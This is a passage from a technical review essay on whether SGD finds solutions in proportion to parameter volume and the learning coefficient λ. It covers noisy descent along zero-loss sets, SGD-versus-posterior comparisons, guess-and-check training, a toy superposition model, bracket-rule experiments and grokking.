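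At the end, 50% of new mutants from the diverse population still worked, compared with 39% from the single-sequence lineages. The difference is statistically significant, and the proteins from the diverse population were also more stable. The original sequence had scored 48%, so diversity mainly preserved robustness that the single-sequence lineages lost through neutral drift. Bloom and colleagues ran only one diverse population because they expected a large population to evolve predictably.

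### Noisy descent along a zero-loss set

A set of parameters that all fit the training data perfectly is the closest thing in a network to a neutral network of genotypes. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, asked how a noisy version of gradient descent moves along such a set. The process follows the equation

dX = −β ∇V dt + √2 dB

where V is the loss, ∇V its gradient, and dB a random push of equal average strength in every direction. When β is large, the gradient is strong compared with the noise, and a process that starts at zero loss cannot stray far from it. The gradient is zero everywhere on the set itself, so one might expect the process to wander along it without any preferred direction.

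One of Larsson's examples is a loss with two parameters, here with exponents of 4 and 2:

V = x₁⁴ x₂²

The loss is zero along both axes. Near a typical point of the x₁-axis, it grows like x₂², so λ is 1/2. Near the x₂-axis, it grows like x₁⁴, so λ is 1/4. At the origin, λ is also 1/4.

Suppose the process starts on the x₁-axis. The noise keeps pushing x₂ away from zero, and the gradient quickly pulls it back. As a result, βV fluctuates around an average of 1/2. But whenever x₂ is not exactly zero, the loss also slopes along the axis, toward the origin. The drift in x₁ is

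−β × 4x₁³x₂² = −(4/x₁) × βV

and putting in the average value of βV gives −2/x₁. At x₁ = 1 the drift is −2, and at x₁ = 0.1 it is −20. A purely random walk along the axis would take infinitely long on average to reach the origin. With this drift, the average time from x₁ = 1 is half a unit.

The drift arises because the region the process occupies varies in width. The process spends its time in a band around the axis where V is below about 1/β. This band extends 1/(√β x₁²) to either side, so it is four times as wide at x₁ = 0.5 as at x₁ = 1. Random movement tends to carry the process into the wider part, and the drift of −2/x₁ equals the rate at which the logarithm of the width changes with x₁.

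When the process reaches the origin, it moves onto the x₂-axis. In the limit of infinite β it never leaves that axis, but at finite β it could return to the x₁-axis. The band around the x₂-axis is much wider. With β = 10,000, it extends 0.1 to either side at x₂ = 1, compared with 0.01 for the x₁-axis at x₁ = 1. The process still drifts toward the origin, now at a rate of −1/(2x₂), but the drift is weak enough that the process passes through the origin and keeps moving in both directions along the axis.

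For other losses, Larsson divides the zero-loss set into strata, which are sets of points with the same λ and multiplicity. The analysis suggests that the process moves to strata with lower λ or, when λ is equal, higher multiplicity. It should end in the most degenerate stratum it can reach without leaving the zero-loss set. With a²b², for example, λ is the same along both axes, but the process should end where they cross, because the multiplicity is higher there.

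There are several gaps between this result and real training:

- The noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point. SGD's noise comes from the choice of training examples and depends on the current parameters.
- The loss must be analytic, which excludes networks with ReLU units.
- The training sample is fixed and β goes to infinity, which in Larsson's model means a learning rate approaching zero. Singular learning theory instead considers the loss over all possible data, with a growing sample.
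- Larsson derives the expected motion within each stratum but does not prove that the process converges to it, or that the motions in different strata join into a single process.

A different assumption about noise could change the result entirely. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) solves a model with more realistic SGD noise and finds that training ends on a line in a higher-dimensional parameter space, whereas the Bayesian posterior for the same problem is spread over the whole space. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) proposes an intermediate picture, in which SGD's steady state is the posterior reweighted by how easily the optimizer can reach each region.

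### Solutions separated by a barrier

Larsson's process can move to a more degenerate solution only if a zero-loss path leads there. Otherwise it has to cross a barrier of higher loss, and the long run may take far longer to arrive. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculated the average waiting time for two separate zero-loss regions whose easiest connection leads over a single pass of height *h*. They assume the same kind of noise as Larsson, with a temperature ε that corresponds to 1/β, and parameters that wrap around like angles. In *d* dimensions, the average time to move from one region to the other is about

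C × ε^(λ − d/2) × (log 1/ε)^(m−1) × exp(h/ε)

where λ and *m* belong to the starting region and *C* is a constant.

The process stays longer in a region with a lower λ. With ε = 0.0001 and equal constants and multiplicities, it stays ten times as long in a region with λ = 1/4 as in one with λ = 1/2. The posterior odds between these regions at *n* = 10,000 are also 10 to 1. The two ratios agree because the pass has the same height from both sides, so it does not affect the share of time spent in each region.

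The barrier height *h* does determine how long the process takes to reach its long-run shares. With *h* = 0.002 and a temperature ε of 0.0001, the factor exp(*h*/ε) is about 490 million. Doubling the temperature reduces it to about 22,000. If training stops before the first crossing, it ends in the region it entered first, regardless of the regions' learning coefficients. The same is true of a population that has not had time to find a rare but fitter phenotype.

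### Reproduction and thickness

Diverse populations and Larsson's process both tend to end up where random changes do little harm, but for different reasons. In a diverse population, robust genotypes leave more surviving descendants. Larsson's process instead follows a single setting of the parameters. It drifts toward degenerate solutions because the region of nearly zero loss is thicker there, and in the long run it spends equal time in equal volumes of equally good settings.

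This makes it more like the blind ant, which spends equal time at every genotype in its network. On the three-genotype path, the ant spends no more time at B than at A or C. But if it could also visit nearly neutral genotypes, and B had more of them around it than A or C, it would spend more time around B. The long-run distribution of Larsson's process therefore matches the free fitness of a monomorphic population better than it matches the result of van Nimwegen and colleagues. Their effect requires many competing individuals, so it has no direct counterpart in training a single neural network.

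The two mechanisms also respond differently to noise. The population effect disappears when mutants become too rare. The pull toward lower λ instead gets stronger as the noise weakens relative to the loss, though training may then take more steps to reach regions with lower λ.

An earlier result connects evolution and SGD, but only for individual steps. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, studied algorithms that train a network by trying random changes to its parameters and keeping the best one. They proved that as the number of trials grows and the changes shrink, the chosen change approaches the step that SGD would take on the same batch of data. This happens because the best small step on a smooth surface is in the direction of steepest descent, and enough random trials will include one close to it.

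"Enough" can be a very large number. For a network with only 100 parameters, fewer than one random direction in 10¹⁶ is within 45 degrees of steepest descent, according to a formula they give. They note that the algorithms can work in practice without such close agreement, and they tested the algorithms on recognizing handwritten digits. Their theorem also requires a nonzero gradient, so it applies while the loss is still falling but not to movement within a zero-loss set, where Larsson's process drifts toward lower λ.

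## Does training find functions in proportion to their parameter volume?

According to the volume hypothesis, training finds low-loss solutions roughly in proportion to the parameter volume they occupy. This is roughly true for wide networks on easy data, but in other settings gradient descent and random sampling find noticeably different functions. Researchers test the hypothesis by comparing trained networks with networks whose parameters are drawn at random, keeping only the random networks that fit the training data. Networks chosen this way follow the simplest form of the Bayesian posterior.

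### A million trained networks

Mingard and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each on the 10,000 training images of the even-or-odd digit task from the first section. They repeated this a million times from different random starting points, stopping each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images. The share of runs that end in a given function estimates the probability that SGD finds it.

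A random network would almost never fit 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues had to approximate the Bayesian posterior. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any fixed set of images approach a joint Gaussian distribution, known as a Gaussian process, whose covariances depend only on the architecture and the images. Conditioning this distribution on the training labels is a standard calculation, so they could draw a million sets of test labels from the approximate posterior without sampling any network parameters.

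There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible labelings of the test images, so the average posterior probability of a labeling is about 10⁻³⁰. Yet a few tens of these labelings, or functions, held 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. For these functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. SGD and posterior sampling found 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD probability and 99.96% of the posterior probability. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior samples.

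Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for other architectures, for movie reviews and images of clothing, and for several variants of SGD. Training settings also affected the results. With the optimizer Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although each function's parameter volume stayed the same. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered the error to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order, which is fair compared with probabilities that span hundreds of orders of magnitude, but the larger batch size more than doubled the error.

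The match was much worse with 20% of the training labels randomized. In this test, which used 50 test images, the optimizer found functions that held 99.3% of the Bayesian posterior probability, but only 24.3% of its runs ended in functions that appeared among the posterior samples. The optimizer's average error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior.

### First arrival or equilibrium

One possible explanation for the close match on clean data is that gradient descent with a little uniform noise samples from the posterior once it reaches equilibrium, so SGD might do so approximately. Mingard and colleagues are cautious about this argument because reaching equilibrium could take prohibitively long. They prefer the analogy with the arrival of the frequent because most of their runs stopped at the first perfect fit, so the result depended on which function a run reached first, not on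 the long-run distribution. Larsson's result about drift toward lower λ doesn't apply to these runs either, because it concerns movement along a zero-loss set.

In this analogy, the functions that training finds most often have large basins of attraction. A function's basin is the set of starting points from which training leads to it. If two functions' volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the one with the larger volume probably also has the larger basin, even if other factors change the basin sizes tenfold or a hundredfold. If the volumes are similar, those other factors can determine which function training finds more often. This would explain the result with randomized labels, since Mingard and colleagues found that label noise makes the posterior less strongly biased toward a few functions.

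The argument is still only a heuristic. The waiting-time formula for evolution relies on mutation producing new phenotypes at random, whereas SGD follows a gradient, and Mingard and colleagues do not derive a corresponding formula for it. They saw a similar match when they trained with another optimizer, Adagrad, for 64 more passes after the first perfect fit, so stopping at the first fit was not essential.

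### What the match covers

The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide layers. In that limit, it leaves out feature learning, the changes training makes to what hidden units respond to. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about networks whose success depends on learning features.

The test sets are also small. Two networks that agree on 100 test images can disagree on others, but doubling the number of test images would roughly square the number of training runs needed, from a million to a trillion.

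The match across 913 shared functions is less surprising than it seems, because errors on different test images were roughly independent under both methods. The probability of a function is therefore close to a product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. If SGD and the posterior tend to make errors on the same images, they will automatically agree on the probabilities of hundreds of functions. The agreement is real, but it involves at most 100 error probabilities, most of them presumably close to zero.

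### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strong version of the volume hypothesis from a weaker, more realistic one. In the strong version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior. They think this is probably false for real networks, partly because SGD does not sample correctly within a single low-loss region. The weaker version holds only that the probability of ending up in a given low-loss region is proportional to the prior volume of its neighborhood. In that case, the architecture determines which functions are common, and the optimizer only has to reach low loss without strongly favoring particular regions.

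*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes one way to test the idea by comparing the volumes of the minima that gradient descent finds with the volumes of other candidate minima. If those that gradient descent finds are much larger, volume could explain why training finds them.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate local volume by measuring how far the parameters can move along random lines before the network's behavior changes too much. In *d* dimensions, volume is proportional to the average of this distance raised to the power *d*. When *d* is in the millions, a few unusually flat directions dominate the average. Plain random sampling misses them and can underestimate the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flat directions more often, using curvature information that the optimizer already collects, and correct for the uneven sampling. Large overestimates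 are very unlikely with this method, so the larger of two estimates is generally the better one.

"Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random" estimates that, for the small language model Pythia 31M, a random draw from the starting distribution would land in the trained model's neighborhood with probability 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 12 decimal digits for each of its 31 million parameters. The paper also reports that networks that overfit and generalize badly have smaller neighborhoods, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

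These measurements can rank networks, but they are too imprecise to test proportionality. For Pythia 31M, a 1% error in the exponent would change the probability by a factor of 10^3,600,000. Each measurement also covers only one neighborhood, so a type of solution with small neighborhoods could still occupy more volume in total if it had enough of them.

### Guessing parameters at random

A more direct test is to train by guessing. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew random parameters until a network labeled every training example correctly, a procedure they call guess and check. With few training examples, networks found this way had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalization does not require a special bias from gradient descent.

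A short calculation shows why guessing can generalize. Suppose a random draw gives the correct function with probability *p*. Guessing then takes at most about 1/*p* tries. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits *n* training examples by luck with probability of about exp(−εn). Among 1/*p* tries, the expected number of such lucky fits is therefore at most

exp(−εn) / p

which is small once ε is well above log(1/*p*)/*n*. If *p* is 10⁻³⁰ and there are 10,000 examples, this threshold is an error of 0.7%. A function does not have to be common in absolute terms for guessing to find it before a bad one, as long as there are enough data.

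Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result of this kind for ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small network of width *w* and depth *d* computes the right function closely enough, and we draw uniformly from all networks of width *W* and depth *D* that fit the data. With high probability, the fraction of inputs on which the drawn network is wrong is then at most of order

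w d W D / n

ignoring logarithmic factors. One can build the small network into the large one by keeping the connections from unused units to used ones close to zero, while the connections into unused units remain free. This constrains about *wWD* weights out of roughly *W*²*D*. With *w* = 10 and *W* = 1,000, about 1% of the weights are constrained.

Madhow and Wang's bound resembles the formula −log *f* = *c* log *k* for a genotype with *c* constrained sites, with *c* about *wWD* and *k* an effective alphabet size. The extra factor of *d* comes from log *k*, because small errors in the weights can grow from layer to layer. They also proved a bound for data with some corrupted labels. Their theorem explains why random sampling can generalize, but it does not show that SGD finds the same functions.

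*Neural Redshift* (2024) also attributes the success of guess and check to the architecture. Chiang and colleagues' results held with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no bias toward simple functions.

### When SGD does better than guessing

Peleg and Hein (2024) argue in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that Chiang and colleagues underestimated SGD. They trained 2,000 small image networks on 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard starting distribution, which uses smaller weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of these networks does not change which label they predict.

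The large starting weights had made SGD stall because they produce large outputs. Once such a network labels the training images correctly, its loss is already close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes. With smaller weights, SGD keeps changing the network after it first fits the training data perfectly, and this increases the margin, the distance between the training images and the boundary where the label changes. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already fit the data perfectly, and the further training almost always improved test accuracy.

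These results contradict the volume hypothesis if it means that SGD acts like random sampling from all networks with no training errors. But SGD was minimizing cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right labels. A posterior based on this loss would also favor larger margins to some extent, so part of the gap may come from how a good fit is defined rather than from SGD failing to follow volume. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When Peleg and Hein compared networks with similar loss after adjusting for scale, SGD still generalized better than random sampling, even after a single pass through the data.

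Network size also affects SGD and guess and check differently. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, increasing width improved SGD but made little difference to guess and check. Increasing depth made guess and check worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that in matrix factorization, a simpler problem, guess and check gets worse with width, eventually becoming inferior to gradient descent, but gets better with depth. The two studies find opposite effects of depth on guess and check, which suggests that no general rule about network size will settle the dispute.

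### Counting networks with more data

Guess and check becomes too slow beyond a few dozen training examples. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that this explained why researchers had reached opposite conclusions. Peleg and Hein used up to 32 examples and found a large advantage for SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026), whose work Pakman and colleagues discuss, used much more data and often found that typical low-loss networks generalized at least as well as those trained with SGD.

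To test sizes in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so volume is a count of settings, as in a genotype space. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958 settings, too many to check one by one. They instead estimated the counts with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time. The algorithm tracks how often the walk visits each combination of training and test accuracy, and penalizes frequently visited combinations so that they become progressively harder to enter. Once the visits are evenly spread, the size of each combination's penalty shows how many settings it has.

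For the smallest network, the table compares the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors to the average accuracy after training. Gradient descent here uses the whole training set at each step.

| Images | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
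| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as the amount of data grows. Random sampling never caught up with the optimizer, but the gap shrank in every comparison between 30 and 300 examples, including those with deeper and wider networks. Between 300 and 600 examples, it shrank in eight comparisons and grew in four.

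Part of the shrinkage could occur because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. With 30 examples of digits, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grew. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The results therefore only partly support the explanation. Binary weights also require a modified training method, which may behave differently from ordinary SGD.

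Pakman and colleagues also object to using volume as a basic explanation, because whether a region generalizes well depends on the test data, not on the region alone. They prefer to say that the architecture makes simple functions common, so good solutions occupy a large volume when the correct function is simple.

### A model with known learning coefficients

None of these tests uses λ. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network small enough that λ can be calculated exactly at some of its solutions. The network compresses six input numbers, only one of which is nonzero in each example, into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct all six. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

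Each of the six inputs has a bias and a two-dimensional weight vector, drawn here as an arrow in the plane, which makes 18 parameters in all. Chen and colleagues showed that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. In the 6-gon, the tips of the six arrows form a regular hexagon. In the 5-gon, the tips of five arrows form a regular pentagon and the sixth arrow has length zero, so the network ignores that input.

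| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

In both cases, λ is half the number of constrained directions. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so the 6-gon has 17 constrained directions and λ = 17/2. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, which frees three more directions and gives λ = 14/2.

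The 6-gon fits better, but the 5-gon is more degenerate. By the free-energy formula, the posterior should therefore favor the 5-gon when data are scarce and the 6-gon when they are plentiful. If we drop the constant terms, the two regions have equal posterior mass when

n × (0.06874 − 0.04819) = (8.5 − 7) × log n

or n / log n = 73, which gives *n* ≈ 445.

Chen and colleagues then added the effect of the prior, a standard Gaussian centered on zero. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, so its prior density is about a sixteenth of the 5-gon's. This adds 2.75 to the right-hand side and moves the predicted switch to *n* = 601. When they sampled from the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

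The constant therefore changed the prediction by 35%, even though the two solutions differ by 1.5 in λ. The close agreement with the samples is encouraging, but the calculation omits other constants, such as how steeply the loss rises around each polygon. Chen and colleagues warn against relying on the comparison below about 400 examples, where the samples were harder to classify and the formula is less trustworthy.

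They trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs started near a 4-gon, and another 400 started from samples of the posterior at *n* = 100. The loss dropped suddenly between plateaus, which matched the losses of known critical points. The estimated λ rose at each drop. SGD thus moved from simpler solutions with higher loss to more complex ones with lower loss, as the posterior does when the amount of data increases.

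But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, even though this is the clearest switch in the posterior. The formula that predicts the switch at 601 examples gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 in favor of the 6-gon at 1,000 examples. The researchers suggest that a barrier or a long distance between two regions can prevent such a move, or make it very unlikely at any given step.

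They therefore propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which every SGD jump from one kind of solution to another has a matching switch in the posterior at some amount of data. The posterior may also switch without a matching SGD jump. Their calculations supported the hypothesis for most of the jumps they observed, but were inconclusive for two that would correspond to switches at very small *n*, where the constants matter most. Even if every jump had a matching switch, the two processes would still differ, because the posterior switches as the data set grows, whereas SGD jumps during training on a fixed data set.

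Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, avoided that mismatch by varying the amount of data for both methods. They studied a single attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in a text, on the task of copying the previous token. Their Bayesian theory predicts that at about 300 training sequences the layer switches abruptly from attending to all positions equally to attending to the previous one. They confirmed the switch by sampling the posterior and by training with Adam. In this case Adam followed the posterior, but on one simple task and with a network chosen to make the theory tractable.

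### Opposing staircases and saddle points

In the toy model, the loss falls in steps while λ rises in steps. Levine posed an open problem named after this pattern, "Opposing staircases", in September 2026. The problem is to prove or disprove that the pattern holds in deep linear networks, where mathematicians can solve the training process exactly.

Starting from small, suitably aligned weights, a deep linear network learns the relation between inputs and outputs one component at a time. In a network with two layers, the learned strength *a* of a component with true strength *s* follows

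τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. If *a* starts at 0.001, a component of strength 1 is half learned at about 3.5τ and one of strength 0.5 at about 6.2τ. When the strengths are far enough apart, the loss falls in a staircase. The order depends on how fast the gradient amplifies each component, and parameter volume does not appear in the equation. If λ turns out to rise at each step, that would be something to explain, since nothing in the equation refers to it.

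However, each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The definition of λ assumes a minimum, around which the volume of nearly-as-good settings shrinks to zero as the tolerance ε does. Around a saddle, this volume doesn't shrink to zero, because it includes all nearby settings with lower loss. For the loss x² − y² near the origin, those settings make up half the area.

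Levine suggests a possible replacement, the two-sided exponent, which is based only on parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. For x² − y², the area these settings occupy shrinks like ε log(1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1 and a multiplicity of 2.

However, the two-sided exponent cannot exceed 1 at such a saddle. Some nearby settings have higher loss than the saddle and others have lower loss, so a surface with the same loss as the saddle separates them. Because the loss changes at a limited rate, all points within a distance of order ε from that surface are within the tolerance, so the volume cannot shrink faster than ε. By contrast, an ordinary minimum with *d* parameters has an exponent of d/2. With this definition, the second staircase could therefore not rise above 1 until training reached a minimum, however many components the network had already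 learned.

As a first check, Levine proposes running the sampling estimator for λ along a simulated staircase, since the estimator returns a number at any parameter setting. That number may be hard to interpret. In the toy model, Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at some highly degenerate critical points and had to adjust the sampler's step size to correct them.

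## When two solutions fit equally well, does the learning coefficient predict which is learned?

In the most direct test so far, researchers changed the training data so that the learning coefficient λ rose for one of two rules that both fit the data perfectly. Networks trained on the new data no longer learned that rule. This supports λ as a predictor, but it does not show that the networks learned the other rule because it had more posterior weight. Studies of delayed generalization, transition times and reinforcement learning provide weaker evidence.

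### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as correct or incorrect. Two rules fit all the training data. Equal-Count accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Nested also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from left to right.

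| String | Equal-Count | Nested | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | accepts | accepts | training, labeled correct |
| `(()(((` | rejects | rejects | training, labeled incorrect |
| `())(()` | accepts | rejects | held out for testing |

The training data contain no strings of the third kind, so a network can reach a perfect training score with either rule. Li and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 such strings and defined held-out accuracy as the share the network rejects. A network that follows Nested scores 1, and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0.

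All 270 networks they trained correctly classified at least 99% of new strings on which the two rules agreed. On the held-out strings, 66 networks scored exactly 0, and 61 of these had one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, scored at least 0.9. Eighteen one-layer networks judged the held-out strings by their first bracket alone, a rule that would have failed on the training data.

Two-layer networks tended to learn Nested, while three-layer networks varied widely. λ could in principle explain an effect of depth, because depth changes the parameter-function map. It is less clear how λ would explain the effect of weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters toward zero during training. Weight decay favored Nested in two-layer networks and Equal-Count in the others. If weight decay acts like a smooth prior, it should leave λ unchanged and affect only the constant.

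### Changing λ through the training data

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet looked for training strings that would change λ more for one rule than for the other. For each string, they estimated a susceptibility, which is meant to measure how much λ at a given solution would rise if that string had more weight in training. Like the estimate of λ, this estimate uses parameters sampled near the solution. It is the negative of the covariance between the overall loss and the amount by which the string's loss exceeds the overall loss.

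They sampled 1,024 training strings and compared susceptibilities in two groups of Li and colleagues' networks: the three with the highest held-out accuracy, about 0.91, and three with accuracies of 0.11 or less. The strings with the largest differences were of two types:

- "Almost nested" strings, such as `(())))`, are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding them should raise λ for Nested.
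- "Almost equal" strings, such as `))()`, have two brackets too many of one kind, and the closing brackets are ahead for much of the string. Adding them should raise λ for Equal-Count.

Both rules reject both types, so adding strings of either type does not make one rule more accurate than the other. Wang and Murfet made two new data sets by removing some of the 100,000 incorrect strings at random and adding many copies of one type. They estimated λ on each data set for 15 of the existing networks, then trained 100 new networks per data set, using ten starting points and ten orderings of the data.

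| Training data | Measured change in λ | Mean held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | fell for both, but more for Nested | 0.497 |

On the original data, most networks learned Equal-Count and some learned Nested. The first intervention worked as designed, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The second was meant to raise λ for Equal-Count but lowered it instead. It lowered λ even more for Nested, so the difference still shifted in Nested's favor, and more networks learned Nested.

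Wang and Murfet suggest that the second intervention went wrong because susceptibilities describe very small changes to the data, and these changes were large. They attribute its weaker effect to how common "almost equal" strings already were. By their counts, about 3,700 of 100,000 random strings are "almost equal" and about 500 are "almost nested", so the interventions multiplied "almost equal" strings by roughly 20 and "almost nested" strings by roughly 70.

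### How far the bracket result supports λ

Wang and Murfet measured λ on old networks whose rules they already knew, and used it to predict how new networks would behave. They chose the strings and the intended direction of each change before retraining, which makes the experiment a stronger test than a correlation found afterward. Still, it has only two interventions, and λ changed as planned in only one of them.

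The new strings also change the gradients, which suggests a simpler explanation. An "almost nested" string looks correct until its last two brackets, so the network gets little practice at spotting earlier violations and a lot at detecting a small difference in counts. In an "almost equal" string, closing brackets often outnumber opening ones from early on, so the violation of nesting is easy to detect. This would explain why the network learned counting from the first data set and nesting from the second. The two explanations are compatible, since λ may partly measure how easy a rule is to learn from given data. But the experiment cannot show that posterior weight caused the change, and Wang and Murfet call the match between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis.

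If λ explains why most networks learned Equal-Count from the original data, Equal-Count should also have had the lower λ there. Wang and Murfet plot λ for the 15 networks on the original data but discuss only how it changed, so they leave this question open.

Even if the rule learned more often had the lower learning coefficient (λ), that would not explain why networks learn a mixture of rules. With 200,000 training strings, a difference of 1 in λ gives posterior odds of 200,000 to 1, ignoring constants. For odds of 3 to 1, the two rules' λ values would have to be within about 0.1 of each other. It seems more likely that the starting point and the order of the data help determine which rule a network reaches, and that the network then stays there.

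It is also unclear how much of the measured change was in λ itself. If a solution fits every string perfectly, changing how often strings occur can make its loss steeper or shallower, but only by a constant factor, and λ stays the same. The estimate can change anyway. Suppose the loss in one direction is *p*w², for which λ is always 1/2. Wang and Murfet's sampler used *t* = 100 and a pull toward the solution of γ = 500, which gives an estimate of

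0.5 × p / (p + 2.5)

This is 0.05 for *p* = 0.25 and 0.25 for *p* = 2.5. The estimate therefore includes some of the steepness that belongs to the constant in the free-energy formula. That may make it a better predictor with limited data, but the experiment therefore did not test the exponent alone.

One could distinguish between these explanations by sampling the posterior for each data set, as Chen and colleagues did in their toy model. If the posterior changed less than the trained networks did, or in a different direction, the gradients would be the better explanation.

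### Generalization long after the data are fitted

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has fitted its training data. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Ben Cullen and colleagues explain it as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower λ. Both solutions have almost no training loss, so λ could again determine which one training favors.

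Their networks learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime *p*. With *p* = 53, for example, 40 + 20 gives 7. The network has *K* hidden units, which square their inputs, and one output for each possible answer. Cullen and colleagues derived a formula for λ in each case:

| Solution | λ | Value for p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | ½ p × min(l, K) | between about 2,800 and 27,100 |
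| Generalizing | ½ K (3p − 1) | about 80,900 |

The memorizing formula assumes the hidden units keep their random starting weights and only the output weights adapt. Each of the *p* outputs then has min(*l*, *K*) constrained directions, where *l* is the number of independent directions the hidden units' responses can span. In the generalizing solution, all the weights matter. Each hidden unit has 2*p* incoming and *p* outgoing weights, but the incoming weights can be scaled up and the outgoing weights down without changing the function, which leaves 3*p* − 1 constrained directions per unit.

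The generalizing solution has the higher of these λ values, but the explanation requires it to have the lower one. The comparison is also uneven because the memorizing formula leaves out the hidden weights. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may effectively use fewer hidden units than it has, which would lower λ. The network would have to use no more than about a third of its units for the generalizing value to fall below even the upper memorizing value.

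The generalizing formula also seems too high for this task. It implies 161,792 constrained directions, but the 53² possible sums have only 53³ = 148,877 output values in total, too few to constrain that many directions independently. Cullen and colleagues describe the formula as a reference value that trained networks may fall below. However, the formula predicts that λ rises in proportion to the number of hidden units, and their estimates for trained networks followed that pattern.

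The measurements support the explanation better than the formulas do. In 100 training runs, the average estimate of λ peaked before the networks began to generalize, then fell as accuracy on new sums rose sharply and training accuracy stayed almost the same. After the networks had generalized, λ kept falling while the total curvature of the loss rose, so it was not simply following the curvature.

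Cullen and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient, λ, at intervals along each run using only the training data, so the estimates did not depend on the test results. But they compared the two afterward and did not use λ to forecast when a run would generalize. They also say that their theory covers which solution the posterior prefers, but not how SGD moves between solutions.

### Does free energy predict how long a transition takes?

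Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy can predict this timing. The hypothesis comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the rate of a reaction to the energy needed to start it. In Lakkapragada's version, the time between memorizing and generalizing depends exponentially on the change in free energy, with a larger drop giving a faster transition. (The signs in the paper's formula are inconsistent, but this reading fits its interpretation of the results.)

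Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition with *p* = 53, and 168 of them grokked. Among those, a larger drop in free energy went with a shorter wait before grokking, but the relationship explained little of the variation. A second experiment used 60 small networks of the kind Chen and colleagues had studied, which go through several transitions in one run. In these networks, a larger drop went with a longer wait, but the relationship reversed under a simpler method of detecting transitions. Lakkapragada called this experiment inconclusive.

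Lakkapragada calculated the change in λ only for networks that had already grokked, so this was not a forecast. Leaving out the other 332 networks could also distort the relationship, because some might have grokked later, after the longest waits.

A more basic problem is that Lakkapragada's hypothesis uses the difference between the two states, while the chemical law and Wang and Zhu's formula for noisy descent both depend on the height of the barrier between them. A weak result here is therefore little evidence about whether λ predicts which solution the posterior favors. Lakkapragada leaves estimating the barrier to future work.

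### Policies in reinforcement learning

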